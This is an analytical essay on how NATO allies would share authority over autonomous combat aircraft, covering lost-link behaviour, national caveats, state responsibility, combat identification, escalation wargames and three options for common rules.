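Officers describe a stricter practice for the network of drones and sensors that NATO is building along its border with Russia and Belarus. According to Știrile ProTV's *Politico*, a Romanian account of an August 2026 Politico report, software may fly the drones while people decide what they hit. Major Ben Schiff, a US Army officer who works on the network's data system, wants to automate the dull parts of the flight because NATO doesn't have a million pilots. He was describing how officers intend to use these drones, and that intention is weaker than an alliance-wide rule and does not cover armed jets.

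### One aircraft and three allies

In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks whose limit applies when two allies share an attack chain but permit lethal action at different points. A hypothetical case with three allies shows how the answer can change during a flight.

In a hypothetical war between NATO and Russia, an American ACP armed with air-to-air missiles is flying over the Baltic Sea. A Dutch F-35 pilot gives it tasks, and a British controller aboard a radar aircraft directs both the pilot and the ACP. The pilot tells the ACP to search a block of airspace for enemy fighters. Jamming then cuts all of the ACP's communication links.

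Each government keeps full command of its own forces and gives NATO a narrower power to direct them during an operation. The British controller probably has only tactical control, which covers the local movements that a task requires. Neither power automatically includes engagement authority. NATO's governments together approve the operation's ROE, which specify who may order which attacks and how far commanders may delegate that authority. An air commander might delegate engagement authority to the controller, who could then clear the Dutch pilot to attack.

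Governments add national caveats to these shared rules. During the 2011 Libya campaign, for example, Dutch F-16s helped enforce the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets. A national officer in an air operation's command centre, called a "red card holder", can refuse a mission on a government's behalf. NATO cannot oblige an ally to break its own law, so an attack involving several allies usually goes ahead only if it meets the strictest limit among them.

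Suppose the United States would let this ACP attack unless somebody objects, Britain would require a person to approve the type of target, and the Netherlands would require a person to approve each target. These limits are invented. While the link works, the Dutch pilot must approve every target, so she is in the loop. Once the link fails, neither she nor the controller can apply their governments' limits. The ACP then has only the instructions in its memory, which are American unless somebody loaded the others before the flight.

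| | Link working | Link lost, approved targets only | Link lost, ACP may choose targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds engagement authority | The Dutch pilot, by delegation | The pilot used it when she approved the target | The commander who allowed unsupervised attacks beforehand |
| Whose limits apply | NATO's ROE and all three countries' caveats | The same, as they stood at approval | Legally the same, but the ACP applies only those in its memory |
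| Who can stop the attack | The pilot or the controller | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who answers first for a mistake | The Netherlands | The Netherlands | The United States, if its commander gave the permission |

Confusion is possible even with a good link. A Dutch pilot trained with aircraft that wait for approval might say nothing when an American ACP announced an attack, and the ACP would then fire. Researchers suspected this kind of mode error in experiments with drone operators, and mixed formations would create more chances for it. Pilots would at least need to know how each ally's aircraft behave.

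Oktenli proposes that each state declare its limit in machine-readable form before allies field a shared system. Planners could then load all three countries' limits, and the ACP could apply the strictest even without a link. This would work for anything an aircraft can measure, such as a boundary or a list of target types, but not for a caveat against attacks that might widen the war. Some governments would also hesitate to store their exact limits in an aircraft that might crash in enemy territory.

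### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the ACP shoots down a civilian cargo aircraft. If the Dutch pilot approved that target before the link failed, the Netherlands is responsible for her decision, provided that the attack broke a rule. The United States may share responsibility if it knew of a software fault and did not disclose it. If the ACP picked the target itself under American instructions, the United States is mainly responsible. Two states can be responsible for the same harm.

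A similar chain led to a strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized, and the explosion killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Prosecutors closed their investigation of Klein in 2010, and Germany's highest civil court rejected relatives' claims for compensation in 2016. The relatives still knew which officer had given the order and which state to sue. Both would have been harder to establish if an ACP had chosen its own target after losing contact with a pilot from one country and a controller from another.

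A state can also be liable for helping. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, makes a state responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act if two conditions hold:

- The assisting state knows the circumstances of the wrongful act.
- The act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it.

The International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007, although the articles are not a treaty. In the Baltic case, both countries helped, because the Dutch pilot gave the ACP its task and the British controller guided it into the area. If there had been only one accident, neither government would have known that an unlawful attack was coming, but this defence would weaken after several. If British officers had read reports that the software often mistook cargo aircraft for bombers and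 still sent the ACP near an air route, Britain could hardly deny knowledge.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make an assisting state responsible. The commission adds in its commentary that the state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Few governments would meet that test over an ally's software error, since none would want the error to happen. If knowledge alone were enough, allies would have more reason to ask how each other's aircraft perform, or a reason to avoid finding out.

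The second condition matters because the allies have joined different treaties. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so if it acted against a rule that binds only the protocol's members, it would have committed no wrongful act for the Netherlands to assist. The difference in obligations would be small here, because customary law requires all three countries to distinguish civilian aircraft from military ones and to take precautions. The Netherlands and Britain would also remain responsible for their own conduct, such as failing to check whether anyone had tested the ACP against civilian traffic.

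Human rights law adds a duty that could continue after the fighting ends. Every NATO member except the United States and Canada is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, but a state owes duties under it only to people within its "jurisdiction". In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people whom NATO bombed at a Belgrade television station were outside the jurisdiction of the states responsible. In 2021 it reached a similar result for the active fighting in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. In July 2025 it took a wider view and held that Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine fell within Russian jurisdiction. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this ruling to a single missile over the Baltic Sea.

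The duty to investigate deaths may apply even where other duties do not. In a 2021 case about the Kunduz strike, the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate and had done so adequately. Britain or the Netherlands might similarly owe the cargo crew's families an effective investigation. Their investigators would need to see what the ACP detected and how it classified the target, but the aircraft and its records belong to the United States. Any agreement to share ACPs should therefore require the owner to release those records after an accident.

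Compensation is simpler in peacetime. NATO's 1951 agreement on forces stationed in other members' territory divides the cost of many claims by formula. If an American ACP on air policing duty wrecked a house in Lithuania, the United States would normally pay 75% and Lithuania 25%. If the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were all responsible, each would pay two-sevenths and Lithuania one-seventh. They would not have to work out which of the three was most at fault, which helps when the software makes that hard to tell. The formula does not apply to war damage or to losses at sea.

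### The precedent of cluster munitions

Allies have fought together under conflicting weapons rules before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs and forbids its parties to help others use them. Most NATO governments joined, but the United States and Türkiye did not, and Lithuania left in 2025. Article 21 lets parties take part in operations with states that might use the weapons. A party still may not use them or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. It must also tell its allies about its obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

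Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about how much help Article 21 allows them to give non-members. Under a 2014 Canadian law, Canadians serving with a non-member's forces may direct or authorise an activity that might involve cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch has argued for a narrower reading, under which a member may join a joint operation but not assist with the banned act.

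Allies may need a similar clause for autonomous weapons. Khaama Press reports that Belgium co-sponsored November's failed proposal for treaty negotiations and that the United States opposed it. If some allies joined a treaty that banned out-of-the-loop attacks, a clause like Article 21 could let the Dutch pilot fly beside an American ACP but forbid her from ordering it to attack unsupervised.

The clause would be harder to apply to aircraft than to bombs. Ground crews load a cluster bomb before take-off, so commanders can know which aircraft carries one. An ACP can become an out-of-the-loop weapon in flight, when an enemy jams its link. A Dutch pilot who sends an ACP into heavy jamming makes an unsupervised attack likely without expressly requesting one. To close this loophole, the clause would have to cover any task that an ally should expect to end in an unsupervised attack.

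### Shared software and combat identification

Oktenli believes that NATO has largely succeeded in making allied machines work together but lacks a common rule on authority. He is right about the lack of a common rule. NATO's technical standard STANAG 4586 lets one ally's control station operate another's drone and its payload, but it doesn't settle whether the operating ally may use force with the drone.

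*NATO's digital arsenal*, a 2026 analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that European countries, and even services within one country, use different command systems that exchange little data. At their Ankara summit, the allies promised to make new drones, AI models and a military cloud interoperable.

One of these limits affects combat identification. NATO's Link 16 network carries processed tracks rather than the radar echoes used to produce them. Each radar system processes its own echoes before sharing tracks, and it discards those it cannot confidently identify, even though a second radar's data might have explained them.

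Shared tracks can also create false agreement. Suppose two sensors each mislabel 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same aircraft for one in 10,000 friendly aircraft. If the second display only repeats the first sensor's track, both displays will be wrong for one in 100. The Dutch pilot and the British controller might believe they had confirmed each other's identification when both were looking at the same American label.

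ECFR reports that newer systems, such as Ukraine's Delta, pool raw data from many sensors, which should help identify aircraft that no single radar can. But ECFR warns that whoever defines the shared standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces, and it worries about dependence on American software. For an armed ACP, that dependence would extend to target selection. An American update could change which objects the aircraft attacks, and European allies would have to review the update themselves or trust that the Americans had. If each ally reviewed updates before installing them, aircraft in the same formation might run different versions with different errors.

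Relying on an ally's information has caused trouble even in strikes by piloted aircraft. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosions killed at least 70 people, many of them civilians. A Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on its partners for information about the target. The Dutch government still had to answer to parliament because Dutch pilots had dropped the bombs.

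The allies' new aircraft will complicate identification further. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* (Newdick, 2026) describes growing allied interest in CCAs and American efforts to make a wide mix of future aircraft work together. Every ACP's software would need to recognise every ally's aircraft, including new ones. Governments guard data on how their stealthy aircraft appear to radar, so an ally's CCA might show up as unknown. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado partly because the battery lacked the codes for a second check on friendly aircraft. A formation from five countries would have more codes to load and more chances to miss one.

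Under an agreement the US Air Force announced in April 2026, the Netherlands will contribute prototype CCAs and join experiments with the unit at Nellis Air Force Base that studies how to use them (Airforce Technology's *USAF partners with Netherlands on CCA development*). The two countries will also work on autonomy software that can run on different aircraft. Hinds expects experiments in Europe to follow. The announcement covers data sharing and compatibility but not engagement authority. The experiments would be an easy way to rehearse it, for instance by cutting the link during a handover between a Dutch and an American pilot and checking whether both correctly predict what the aircraft does.

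### Wargames on mass and escalation

The best-known wargame on CCAs is about Taiwan, not Europe. For a study published in February 2024, the Mitchell Institute had three teams of American military and industry experts plan an air campaign against a Chinese invasion in 2030, using several notional CCA designs. The teams generally sent CCAs ahead of crewed aircraft as sensors, decoys, jammers and missile carriers, to draw out and weaken Chinese air defences. They preferred large numbers of fairly cheap aircraft to a few expensive ones.

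The game supports JAPCC's argument for mass, but its evidence is only the judgment of people who know air combat. Players can find a good use for an aircraft without testing whether its software works. The institute also belongs to an association that promotes American air power, so sceptical analysts should repeat the exercise. The game's lessons are about the aircraft's numbers and roles, not about how supervised and unsupervised attacks compare.

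Anderson wants NATO to run similar games with the defences of Kaliningrad and the distances of the Arctic. The results could differ a great deal from those for the western Pacific, where range is a major problem and much of the fighting would be over open sea. Around the Baltic, distances are short, several allies share the airspace, and civilian ships and aircraft are close by.

RAND, an American research organisation, examined escalation in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Experts played out a crisis in East Asia in which China and North Korea faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all sides had advanced autonomous systems. RAND drew three lessons that bear on NATO:

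- The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.
- Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve.
- Crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how often it would happen. The lesson about crewed systems counts against JAPCC's proposal that NATO use ACPs' constant presence and tolerance of risk to signal resolve. An enemy may reason that a government willing to lose an aircraft has not committed much by sending it. An enemy also can't see an aircraft's autonomy settings, so to signal through them NATO would have to announce that its ACPs could now fire without approval, and its 32 member governments would have to support the announcement for it to be believed.

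A state may be less likely to escalate after losing an uncrewed aircraft than after losing a crewed one. In a study published in 2022, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compared groups of national security professionals who played the same crisis. Groups that lost a drone to enemy fire responded with more restraint than those that lost a crewed aircraft. His result applies to the loss of drones, not to attacks by machines, which were the subject of RAND's finding on speed. Russia might also show restraint after losing a drone, but it would be less forgiving if an ACP killed a Russian pilot by mistake.

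That risk also exists in peacetime. Hinds describes Russian incursions as few and limited, with no build-up of forces opposite Poland or the Baltic states, but he worries that such "hybrid activity" could escalate. An unsupervised ACP could escalate it without anyone deciding to.

No public wargame appears to have compared in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop CCAs over Europe. NATO could have several groups play the same Baltic crisis under different lost-link rules, then compare missions completed, wrong attacks and unintended escalation.

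### Three ways to set the rules

NATO could adopt a common minimum rule, leave the matter to national rules and caveats, or allow out-of-the-loop attacks only in defined zones or against defined targets.

A common minimum might forbid any ACP in a NATO operation to attack a target that no person has selected. Every pilot would then know what an ally's aircraft would do after losing its link. The allies already have some shared vocabulary. In September 2026 the 128 members of the UN weapons convention accepted a definition that covers "one or more" weapons working together to identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The definition could therefore include a reconnaissance ACP that passes targets straight to an armed one, even if the two belonged to different allies.

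NATO looks unlikely to agree on the rule itself, because it decides by consensus, the American and British governments want to keep the option of removing the person in some circumstances, and the UN talks may not produce a binding rule for the allies to adopt. The Pentagon is moving faster with Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be its first new command since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The allies would be more likely to agree on a more modest minimum. Each ally could promise to declare what its aircraft will do if they lose their link before another ally takes control of them, and a shared ACP that lost its link would return to base or hold its fire unless every participating government had agreed otherwise.

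National rules with caveats need no new agreement and respect each parliament's wishes. They work well when a red card holder has an hour to consider a mission, but with an ACP the holder may have a minute or less. They would also push the hardest missions onto the allies with the loosest rules. If Dutch aircraft had to hold their fire under jamming and American ones did not, a commander would send the American ones to Kaliningrad. The Netherlands would keep to its principle while benefiting from attacks it would not carry out itself, which might strain relations with its allies and its voters.

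Limits by zone or target would confine out-of-the-loop attacks to cases where the software is most reliable and the fewest people are at risk. Defence against attack drones, which Hinds describes, is a natural candidate because the targets carry no crew. But a propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at roughly the speed of a light aircraft, so the software could confuse the two unless civilian pilots stayed away. Current incursions are also small enough for people to approve each shot. The case for removing the supervisor is stronger in a mass raid, when a controller might face 50 drones at once and the government would probably have closed the airspace already.

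Against Russian air defences, NATO could allow unsupervised attacks on certain military radars inside a marked area and keep a person in the loop for everything else. This would preserve much of the value of large numbers in JAPCC's Baltic scenario without letting ACPs choose targets among crewed aircraft. It would not help with launchers whose radars are off.

A zone also protects people only if the aircraft can determine its own position. Interference with satellite navigation is common around the Baltic, and Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because of it. A good inertial system, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, might drift by a few hundred metres in ten minutes, so planners could leave a margin at the zone's boundary. False satellite signals are more dangerous because they can cause an aircraft to use the wrong position.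 An ACP should therefore lose its permission to fire when its navigation sources disagree.

| Option | What allies must agree on | After the link fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum rule | One limit for all 32 members | Every ally's ACP obeys the same limit | Any government can block it |
| National rules and caveats | Nothing new | Behaviour depends on the owner and on what planners loaded | Confusion in mixed formations |
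| Defined zones or targets | Places, times and target types for each operation | Unsupervised attacks continue inside the limits | Depends on accurate navigation and cleared airspace |

NATO could combine these options. Governments could keep their caveats, promise to declare lost-link behaviour, and let a NATO commander open a zone for unsupervised attacks during an operation. The commander would still need permission from any country whose territory the zone covers. For a zone over Lithuania, the Lithuanian government would have to accept that an ally's aircraft may fire over its towns with nobody able to stop it. A zone over the open Baltic would require warnings to ships and airlines.
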